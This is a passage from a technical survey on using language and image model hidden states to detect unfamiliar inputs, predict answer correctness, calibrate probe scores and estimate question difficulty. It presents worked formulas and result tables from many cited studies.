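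Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. In all twelve networks tested, which varied in size, the best available score stayed below the ceiling described in the previous section, set by a classifier trained on both groups of images. Much of the gap disappeared when Li and colleagues selected the right directions for the Mahalanobis distance. The activations often contained the information needed to separate the two groups, but finding the right directions required examples of the unfamiliar images.

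When Fort and colleagues gave a simple classifier one example image from each unfamiliar class, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose to 0.987. So if a system's operators can anticipate what kinds of unfamiliar input it will receive, a few examples may help more than a better distance formula. Li and colleagues would reply that in applications such as driving, new unfamiliar inputs may not resemble earlier ones.

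Their objection is also stronger against some uses of distance than others. In many applications, the goal is to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and where an input came from matters only as a clue. Ramalho and Miranda tested distance scores on an ImageNet classifier. For predicting errors on ordinary test images, the average distance to the nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.772 and the Mahalanobis distance had 0.786, compared with 0.844 for the maximum probability. Ramalho and Miranda suggest that most of these errors involve images close to the training data that the network cannot tell apart. For detecting images from unknown ImageNet classes, the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the maximum probability, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.818.

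A small network that received both the neighbours and the maximum probability did better than either alone on both tasks, scoring 0.862 for errors and 0.846 for unknown classes. It was trained only on the classifier's mistakes on familiar data, so it needed no unfamiliar examples. It beat the best single score by only about 0.01 to 0.02. These results support using distance as one signal among several, but give little support for rejecting inputs on distance alone.

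### Language models and missing training data

All of the distance scores above require hidden states from the training data, or at least their means and covariances. For most language models, only the company that built the model can calculate these, because the training text isn't public. Pre-training text also has no natural division into classes, although Kamoi and Kobayashi's single-mean distance doesn't need one.

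The usual workaround is to measure the distance to a smaller reference set, such as the examples for one task. Ren and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model, to detect requests outside a digital assistant's known range. Before BERT was fine-tuned, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative version had 0.920. After fine-tuning on the known requests, both had about 0.98, and the maximum probability had 0.970. Distance therefore improved only slightly on the maximum probability once the model had been trained for the task. Because the distance was measured from the task's examples, it also could not show whether BERT had read similar text in pre-training.

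Other researchers look for traces of pre-training in the hidden states. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state down into a limited number of active features, many of them interpretable. They gave Gemma 2 models the names of athletes, films, cities and songs, and sorted the names by whether the model could correctly state facts about them. Some features were active mainly for names the model knew, and others mainly for names it didn't.

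The features also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" features, the model declined to answer questions about well-known people and places. Strengthening the "known" features led it to invent facts about names it would otherwise have said it didn't recognize. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model uses the information. But the features concern the name rather than the question, and a model can have learned a great deal about a famous footballer and still give the wrong name for the player's first school.

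Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) directly studied how hidden states relate to training data in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using OLMo and GPT-J, two models whose training data are public. For a relation such as "is the capital of", they tested whether a single linear function could turn the hidden state for a country into the hidden state for its capital. Such functions consistently worked once the paired terms had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo's training data, or about 2,000 times in GPT-J's, though they sometimes worked for rarer pairs too.

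They then did the reverse, using a regression to estimate how often a term had appeared in the training data from how well these linear functions worked. Its error stayed low when they applied it to a different model trained on different text. In principle, outsiders could use this method to estimate how familiar a fact is to a model whose training data are secret. It works for facts that fit a simple relation, and there is no equivalent yet for an arbitrary prompt.

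A more specific question is whether a model was trained on a particular text. In *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a copy of the model on some texts but not others, then trained a probe to distinguish the two groups from the copy's hidden states. They used the probe to judge whether other texts had been in the model's original training data.

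Results in this area need careful checking because the texts a model was trained on and the texts used for comparison often differ in other ways. In many tests, the comparison texts are newer. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple classifiers did better than published detection methods on several common test sets by looking only at the text, for instance at the dates mentioned in it, without using the language model. A probe on hidden states could rely on the same differences, since hidden states also contain information about dates and style. To show that a probe detects training texts, researchers would need to compare texts from the same source and period that differ only in whether the model was trained on them.

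## Predicting from hidden states whether an answer will be correct

A correctness probe is trained on examples of a network's correct and incorrect answers, whereas distance scores use no information about its mistakes and so can predict errors only indirectly. Most research on these probes concerns language models answering trivia, arithmetic or programming questions, which software can mark.

### Building a correctness probe

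The procedure that Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* is typical. They put a set of questions to a model, let it answer freely, and compared each answer with a reference answer. Matching answers got the label 1 and the others got 0. They left out refusals, which are easy to recognize without a probe. For each remaining answer they stored a hidden state h from a chosen layer and token, and trained a linear probe on these states. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which estimates

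p(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training finds the weights w (one per coordinate) and the constant b that minimize

−Σ [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is the label, and the last term is the penalty on large weights. If a hidden state is (2, 1), the weights are (1, −0.5) and b is 0.2, then w · h + b is 1.7 and the estimate is 0.85.

If a researcher picks the layer and token that score best on the test questions, the reported result will partly reflect luck, since a model with 32 layers that writes a 50-token answer produces 1,600 hidden states to choose from. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training questions and then testing once on the remaining fifth, for each of 50 random splits. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer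 29 in 13, and one of six other layers in the rest, so no layer was clearly the best.

When the data include several answers to each question, all the answers to a given question must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can recognize a question from training and reproduce its usual label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that this kind of leakage inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model. The last step is to test the probe on questions from a different source, since questions in real use rarely match the training set.

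### When to read the hidden state

A probe can read the hidden state after the question, during the reasoning or after the answer. Reading after the question requires only the prefill. But that hidden state is the same whatever the model goes on to write, so a right answer and a wrong answer sampled for the same question get the same score. Such a probe can at best estimate how often the model answers that question correctly. A probe that reads after the answer can take the particular answer into account, but the model has to generate the whole answer first.

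Orgad and colleagues compared positions on ten datasets. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on three of them: TriviaQA (trivia questions), Winobias (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and a set of mathematics questions.

| Token at which the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| End of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
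| End of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The exact answer is the part of the response that determines whether it is right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Probes did best on these tokens with nearly all the models and datasets, but finding the tokens automatically took a second language model, which adds computation. Many earlier probes read the end of the response, which on average worked no better than reading the end of the question. Much of what those probes detected may therefore have been present in the hidden states before the model wrote anything.

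### From "I know" to semantic entropy

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added an extra output to the model for this estimate and retrained the whole model, so the extra output was not strictly a probe.

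Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions, and its estimates were well calibrated there. Without further training, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.687 on writing Python functions and 0.624 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The estimates also depended on information in the prompt. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer.

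Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's hidden states can be used to tell if a statement it reads is true. They wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, for example that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1 (true) or 34 (false). They trained a small neural network on the hidden states for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. The same classifier reached only 54% with hidden states from BERT. Whether a statement is true is related to, but different from, whether the model would have produced the right answer itself.

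A third approach avoids marking answers altogether. It relies on semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Software samples about ten answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean "Paris", H is 0. If seven mean "Paris", two "Lyon" and one "Nice", H is about 0.80. High values suggest that the model is guessing, but sampling makes each question five to ten times as expensive.

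In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regressions to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. They needed sampling only to create the training labels. The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task, and did only slightly worse when given the hidden state from before the first token of the answer.

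### Question-only probes on six models

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested probes that read only the last token of the question, on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used an even simpler probe than logistic regression. It takes the average hidden state for questions the model answered correctly, μ_right, and the average for the others, μ_wrong, and scores a new question by its position along the line between them:

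w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

where m is the midpoint of the two averages. If μ_right is (3, 1) and μ_wrong is (1, 1), then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A hidden state of (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, and its unusual second coordinate makes no difference. This is a demanding test, because it succeeds only if right and wrong answers differ along a single direction.

The probe was trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other datasets without retraining. Three covered facts, namely the birth years of notable people, the countries where cities are located, and the countries that won particular Olympic gold medals. The other two were GSM8K and a set of simple arithmetic problems such as 5 plus 2. All the questions were open-ended, because models can get multiple-choice questions right by chance. A separate set of 10,000 TriviaQA questions was used only to choose the layer. The table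 gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Layer | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76 of 80 | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 22 of 28 | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 44 of 64 | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
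| Mistral 7B | 16 of 32 | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 18 of 36 | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

In all six models, the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The probe worked reliably when trained on about 160 labelled questions, and training on 2,560 gave the same performance as training on all 48,540.

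The researchers compared the probe with classifiers that used only an embedding of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, the best of these text classifiers beat the probe for every model, with AUROCs between 0.834 and 0.898. On birth years and cities, the probe beat the best text classifier for every model. For Llama 3.3 70B on cities, the probe scored 0.880 and the best text classifier 0.672. The text classifiers had apparently learned which kinds of TriviaQA question are hard, which helps little on other datasets, while the hidden states contained more general information about the model. Asking the models to state their confidence usually worked worse than the probe, though Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 on arithmetic. The comparison did not include output probabilities, which are a stronger baseline.

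The probe did little better than guessing on GSM8K, and training it on more TriviaQA data did not help. Part of the problem was the layer, since reading Llama 3.3 70B at layer 32 instead of 76 raised the AUROC from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K and from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified about 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with about 50% for probes trained on TriviaQA. (These accuracies appear to weight right and wrong answers equally.) So the hidden states do contain some information about success at mathematics, but in directions that a probe doesn't learn from trivia questions.

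The hidden states may also contain less information about whether a math answer will be correct, because solving a word problem depends on several steps the model has not yet carried out, whereas recalling a birth year depends largely on what it has stored. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests they mostly answered without writing out their working. A probe might do better on models that reason at length, though it would have to predict the outcome of a much longer process.

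Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt did not offer this option. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below even those that the models attempted and got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction represents confidence. Individual cases fit this reading. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring correct answers on birth years included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one high-scoring error put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882. But the probe's training data counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which pulls μ_wrong towards such questions. Some of the AUROC may therefore come from predicting abstention, which users can already see in the model's reply. Orgad and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding refusals.

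### Transfer to new tasks

Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but most of this advantage disappeared when they subtracted the AUROC of a score that uses only the logits of the answer tokens. The above-chance AUROCs therefore don't by themselves show that a model represents correctness in the same way for every task. The probes outperformed the logit score mainly when the training and test tasks required similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. The study also counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, in case a signal was reversed on the new task, which favored the probes because a reversed signal in real use would lead people to trust the wrong answers.

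This agrees with the results on question-only probes, which transferred from trivia to questions about birth years and cities but not to word problems. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of correctness. A weaker interpretation is that a probe learns whatever distinguishes right from wrong answers in its training data, and that similar tasks share more of these differences. Under both interpretations, a probe trained on one kind of question needs to be tested on another kind before anyone relies on it there.

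Training a probe to predict semantic entropy (how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning) instead of correctness can make it better at detecting wrong answers on new tasks. Kossen and colleagues found that the two kinds of probe did about equally well on the tasks used for training, but on new tasks the semantic entropy probes had higher AUROCs in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. They suggest that the variety of a model's answers is easier to find in its hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. Sampling ten answers and calculating semantic entropy directly still worked better than the probes.

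Semantic entropy misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. Probes in general have trouble with such errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognize different patterns in the answers. The probes had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Hidden states therefore seem to be a much better signal of inconsistent answers than of consistent errors.

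### Reading during the reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and often reach several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. The probe was accurate and well calibrated, and could predict correctness even before the model had finished stating the intermediate answer. Stopping the reasoning once the probe predicted that an answer was correct reduced the number of tokens by 24% without reducing performance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models represent correctness but fail to use this information, since they often continue reasoning after reaching the right answer.

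Testing a probe during reasoning can also mislead, because the text may already contain the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times for each token. In an early test on logic puzzles, the probe read everything before the line marked as the final answer. A later check found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one.

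The revised test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from responses that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens the model had written. Given two responses to the same question, one that ended up right and one that ended up wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. There were 73 such pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 64% to 84%. A separate language model, fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well. This means much of the information was available in the text, and the probe's advantage here is mainly that it needs little compute.

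In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about their own reasoning. A probe that combined the hidden states from before and after this question predicted how often the model would finish correctly, even though nobody had answered the question yet. It did better than a probe using either state alone. Acting on the predictions did not help much, because when the system answered the question and let the model revise its work, the revision was as likely to ruin a correct solution as to fix a wrong one. Knowing that an attempt will probably fail is not enough to repair it, so the signal may be better used to decide when to pass a problem to another model.

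### Succeeding for the wrong reason

As the first section described, a probe can do well merely by recognizing a question's category or difficulty. Length is another such shortcut. Di Cicco trained a question-only probe on 444 programming tasks to predict whether code by Qwen3-4B would pass its tests, and obtained an AUROC of 0.881. The number of tokens in the prompt predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657 on its own. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line for each coordinate j of the hidden state and kept only the remainder:

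h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · length)

A probe on these remainders still reached 0.842, so length explains little of the result. Difficulty could explain much more. The tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not check how well the tier alone would predict success. Di Cicco also limited each program to 1,024 tokens, so some failures may only mean that the model reached the limit. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how large that effect can be. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of the model's GSM8K answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that software could read counted as correct. A probe trained on labels from the shorter limit would have learned to predict which solutions were long as much as which were wrong.

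A probe can also predict the label from the format of the answer. Kossen and colleagues noticed suspiciously high probe scores for Llama 2 7B on a biomedical dataset, even in early layers. It was their only dataset with many yes-or-no questions. Such questions allow few different answers, so their semantic entropy tends to be low, and a probe could do well just by recognizing them.

With multiple-choice questions, a probe may detect an answer's letter rather than its content. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated the two by reassigning the letters A to D while leaving the answer texts in order, without retraining the probes. Just after the last option, probes on the middle layers could still identify the position of the correct text but not its new letter. Near the point where the model gives its answer, the reverse was true. Two probes with the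 same accuracy on ordinary questions could therefore be detecting different things, depending on where they are applied.

Comparing answers to the same question rules out question difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success. *LUMOS* (2026) builds this comparison into the training data by giving each question exactly one right and one wrong answer. The answers also need similar origins, because if the right ones came from an answer key and the wrong ones from the model, a probe could learn to recognize the model's style. Orgad and colleagues had their probe choose among 30 answers that the model had written to each question. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question on which the model had no clear preference for the right answer.

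Question-only probes need a different test because they give every answer to a question the same score. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text and looked at TriviaQA questions that only one could answer. If P(IK) measured general difficulty, both models would give similar estimates for these questions.

| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
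|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B's average P(IK) | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher estimates to the questions it could answer, but only by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Part of the signal was specific to the model, and a large part probably reflected how hard the questions are for models in general. This distinction matters when deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model, because the stronger model may also get the question wrong if it is hard for every model.

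Other controls change the input and check whether the probe's score changes as it should. Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to TriviaQA questions, which raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's entropy estimates also fell, although its training data included no such passages. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) altered the form of true and false statements and probed the altered versions. It concludes that the representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance.

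### From a score to a probability

Logistic regression produces numbers between 0 and 1, but they are not automatically calibrated probabilities. The difference-of-means score doesn't even have a fixed range. The usual remedy is to take labelled answers that played no part in training and fit a second logistic regression with the probe's score s as its only input:

p = σ(a · s + c)

This has only two numbers to fit, so a few hundred answers are often enough. It does not change the order of the scores as long as a is positive, so the AUROC stays the same.

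A common source of miscalibration is a training set with a different share of right answers than the model produces in use. If t is the share of right answers in training and r the share in use, the corrected estimate p′ follows from

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(t/(1 − t))

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers assigns an answer a 0.2 probability of being right, but the model is right 90% of the time in use. The corrected probability is 0.69, so someone who took 0.2 literally would discard many right answers. The correction assumes that right answers produce the same kinds of hidden state in the probe's training data as in use, and that wrong answers do too.

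That assumption often fails on new kinds of text. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their classifier to 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, it labelled about 70% of them true, but only 48.6% of the 245 were true. At the best layer, its accuracy was 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5. Choosing the threshold on 30% of the sentences moved it to about 0.88 and raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The classifier had been trained on nearly equal numbers of true and false statements, so the change in the share of true sentences was much too small to explain the shift in the threshold.

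Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found even larger failures. On arithmetic questions, the probe trained on TriviaQA for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.835, but its accuracy was only 52% with a threshold chosen on TriviaQA. A probe trained on arithmetic reached 94% accuracy. On questions about cities, the TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840 but an accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The probes still ranked the questions well, but nearly all the scores fell on one side of the threshold.

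Summary measures of calibration also need a baseline. Luo and colleagues report Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, of 0.157 for their smallest Qwen3 model and 0.121 for the largest. Lower is better, but a probe can score low simply because the model is usually right. On a set of competition problems, the largest model's majority vote over several attempts was right 88.5% of the time. Assigning a probability of 0.885 to each of those answers would give a Brier score of 0.102. The reported scores alone therefore do not show that the probe distinguishes correct attempts from incorrect ones.

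Probabilities that are calibrated over a mixture of tasks can also be too high or too low on each one. Kadavath and colleagues' estimates were mostly too low on tasks outside TriviaQA. Training on four tasks together raised the AUROC on GSM8K, which was not among them, from 0.624 to 0.752, but the estimates on GSM8K went from mostly too low to too high. A threshold based on such probabilities needs checking against labelled answers from each kind of question it will be applied to.

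## Estimating how difficult an input is

A probe that uses only the question can at best estimate how hard that question is. But a question can be hard for people, for language models in general, or for one particular model, and the same questions can rank very differently on these three kinds of difficulty.

### Measures of difficulty

The simplest measure is the share of people who answer correctly. This depends on who took the test, since a question that 60% of professional mathematicians solve is much harder than one that 60% of schoolchildren solve. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, corrects for this by placing questions and test-takers on one scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, test-taker m has an ability θ_m, question i has a difficulty β_i, and

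P(m answers i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m − β_i)))

A test-taker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from a table of right and wrong answers. It can compare the difficulty of questions that different groups answered if the groups had some questions in common.

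The Rasch model assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If question A has a lower β than question B, every test-taker is more likely to answer A correctly than B. The model can therefore describe someone who is weaker overall, but not someone who is good at algebra and bad at geometry.

A third measure is one model's own success rate. Researchers sample K answers to the same question and calculate

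ŝ = (number of correct answers) / K

This estimate is noisy when K is small. If the true rate is 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 with five samples and 0.07 with fifty.

The result also depends on what counts as success. Suppose each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being right. Then at least one of five attempts is right 92% of the time, but a majority vote over the five is right only 32% of the time if all the wrong attempts give the same answer.

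### Where people and models differ

A question about a rare drug interaction may be hard for most medical students but easy for a language model whose training data mentions the drug many times. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how common such cases are. They gave 21 language models 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam, each tried out on more than 300 students. Of the third that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of all the questions. Difficulty for students therefore made little difference to how well the models did.

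Li and colleagues then fitted a Rasch model to the language models' answers and compared the resulting difficulties with those for students. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on two reading tests and 0.39 on SAT math. The medical figure is low partly because the models solved most of the questions, which left little variation to compare.

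*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) selected the six topics in a French trivia collection on which models did worst, and gave the same questions to five French speakers. The people did better than the models, and their scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. The models scored close to chance at every level. Selecting their worst topics explains the low scores, but not why they found beginner questions no easier than expert ones. That is probably because their training data contained little about these topics.

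For some types of reasoning, people and models agree more on which problems are hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.668 between human and model accuracy on 160 problems. People were right 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models failed. Whether human difficulty can be used to estimate model difficulty therefore depends on the type of question.

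Asking a model to rate a question's difficulty works poorly. In Li and colleagues' study, models' difficulty ratings predicted their own errors with an average AUROC of 0.56, and GPT-5 reached 0.67. However, the prompt included the correct answer and asked about difficulty for students, so the study did not directly test self-knowledge. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of economics exam problems without solving them. The ratings identified the hardest problems but barely distinguished among the rest, with accuracy of about 67% in both of the quarters rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated easy.

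### Prediction depth

An early attempt to read difficulty from hidden states measured how many layers an image classifier needs to settle on its answer. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, called this number the prediction depth. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and store their hidden states at the input, after each of a series of layers, and at the output.
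2. For a new image, find the 30 nearest training images at each of these points. Their most common label is the guess at that layer.
3. Record the first layer from which this guess and all later ones match the network's final answer.

Suppose the final answer is "bird", and the guesses from the input onwards are ship, bird, aeroplane, bird, bird and bird. If the input is layer 0, the prediction depth is 3. The match at layer 1 doesn't count because the guess changes again at layer 2. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so it works for new images.

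Baldock and colleagues tested three types of network on four image collections. Average prediction depth was lowest for pictures of clothing, followed by house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This order matches how hard the tasks seem to people. They also trained 250 networks on different random selections of the data. When an image had a low prediction depth, nearly all the networks gave it the same label, and the label was more likely to be correct. Networks also tended to learn such images earlier in training. When an image had a high prediction depth, its label depended heavily on the random choices made in training.

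But some images with low prediction depth were nearly always misclassified. Birds flying against a blue background look like aeroplanes, and the networks consistently settled on the wrong label in their early layers. Like semantic entropy, prediction depth misses consistent errors.

For some other images, the prediction from a middle layer was much more accurate than the final answer. On the 100 clearest cases, the nearest neighbours at layer 4 gave the right label 98% of the time, compared with 25% for the full network. Finding these cases required knowing how the network processed each image when it was in the training set with its correct label, so the method cannot pick them out among new images.

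Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models by applying the model's output layer to the hidden state at each layer to see which token the model would predict there. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) uses the share of tokens whose probabilities settle only in the last layers to measure how much effort a response took. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) found that the depth at which a model settles on a word helps predict how long people take to read it, even after accounting for how surprising the word is.

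This measure may have a narrow range in practice. In five of the six models in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), more than half of all tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. The measure also describes single tokens rather than whole inputs, and even a hard proof consists mostly of words that are easy to predict.

### Human difficulty in 60 language models

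To estimate the difficulty of whole questions, researchers have returned to probes. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes predicted a difficulty score for each question from the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table gives the Spearman correlation for the best model on each set of questions.

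| Questions | Whose results set the difficulty score | Best correlation | Reduction in the gap to 1 for a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, a school mathematics competition | People | 0.88 | 10% |
| Codeforces, programming contests | People | 0.81 | 14% |
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | Language models | 0.58 | 5% |

The last column follows from a formula that Lugoloobi and Russell fitted to the results, where ρ is the correlation, N the number of parameters, and C and α constants:

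1 − ρ = C · N^(−α)

For AMC, α was 0.045, and 10^(−0.045) is about 0.90, so size helped only slightly. Even models with half a billion parameters reached correlations of about 0.82 to 0.84. A model can represent which problems people find hard without being good at competition mathematics. Further training on programming tasks raised the Codeforces correlation by 0.03 to 0.04 in some 7-billion-parameter models and lowered it by about 0.05 in most 32-billion-parameter ones.

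Lugoloobi and Russell also trained probes at each step of reinforcement learning that rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for correct answers to math problems. The model's accuracy on a separate test rose from 64.7% to 76.2%. The probes for human-labeled difficulty did as well or better as training went on, while those for the GSM8K scores got worse in the early and middle layers, by up to 50%. They conclude that human labels capture a stable signal that training strengthens, while labels derived from models become misaligned as models improve.

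The evidence for this conclusion is limited. It comes mainly from a single training run, and the human and model labels belong to different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The GSM8K scores came from a public leaderboard of other models, so they measure how hard a question was for those models, not for the model whose hidden states the probe used.

To test whether the difficulty direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states of the same Qwen model during generation. Shifting the states towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems at all difficulty levels and shortened responses. Without the shift, the model sometimes repeated one word until it reached the length limit, so the improvement may come from preventing this kind of failure rather than from the model treating the problem as easier.

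Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the signal in attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B, some heads in the last layer appeared to respond to easy problems and others to hard ones. Amplifying the "hard" heads and suppressing the "easy" ones raised the probe's average estimate for level 3 problems from 2.7 to 3.8. But when they repeated the test with a newly trained probe, amplifying the "easy" heads and suppressing the "hard" ones lowered its estimates by 0.135, while changing random heads lowered them by 0.370. The Qwen results therefore do not show that the chosen heads have a special role, though the results for another model were better.

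### Difficulty for the model itself

A probe can instead learn from the model's own results. In *The LLM Already Knows*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) called a question easy if a model answered it correctly on all three attempts, and hard otherwise. They trained a small network to estimate how good the final answer would be from the hidden state at any point in a response. The network's target was the actual result at the last token and its own estimate one token later at every earlier token, so information about the result gradually spread back to the start. For a new question, the network read only the hidden state before the first token of the answer.

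For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the AUROC was 0.94 on a broad set of questions about images, compared with 0.81 for a method that checks whether repeated answers agree. On visual mathematics problems, the figures were 0.86 and 0.79. The comparison did not include a classifier that uses only the question's text or category. These test sets cover many subjects, so recognizing the subject could explain some of the result.

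In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison between human and model difficulty, using both kinds of label for the same AMC questions. They trained one set of probes to predict the human difficulty score and another to predict the model's success rate. They also trained a text baseline using only the words in the question. The table gives the Spearman correlations on new questions for two Qwen models and for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three settings for how long it reasons.

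| Predictor and target | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, human difficulty | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Words only, human difficulty | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Probe, model's success rate | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
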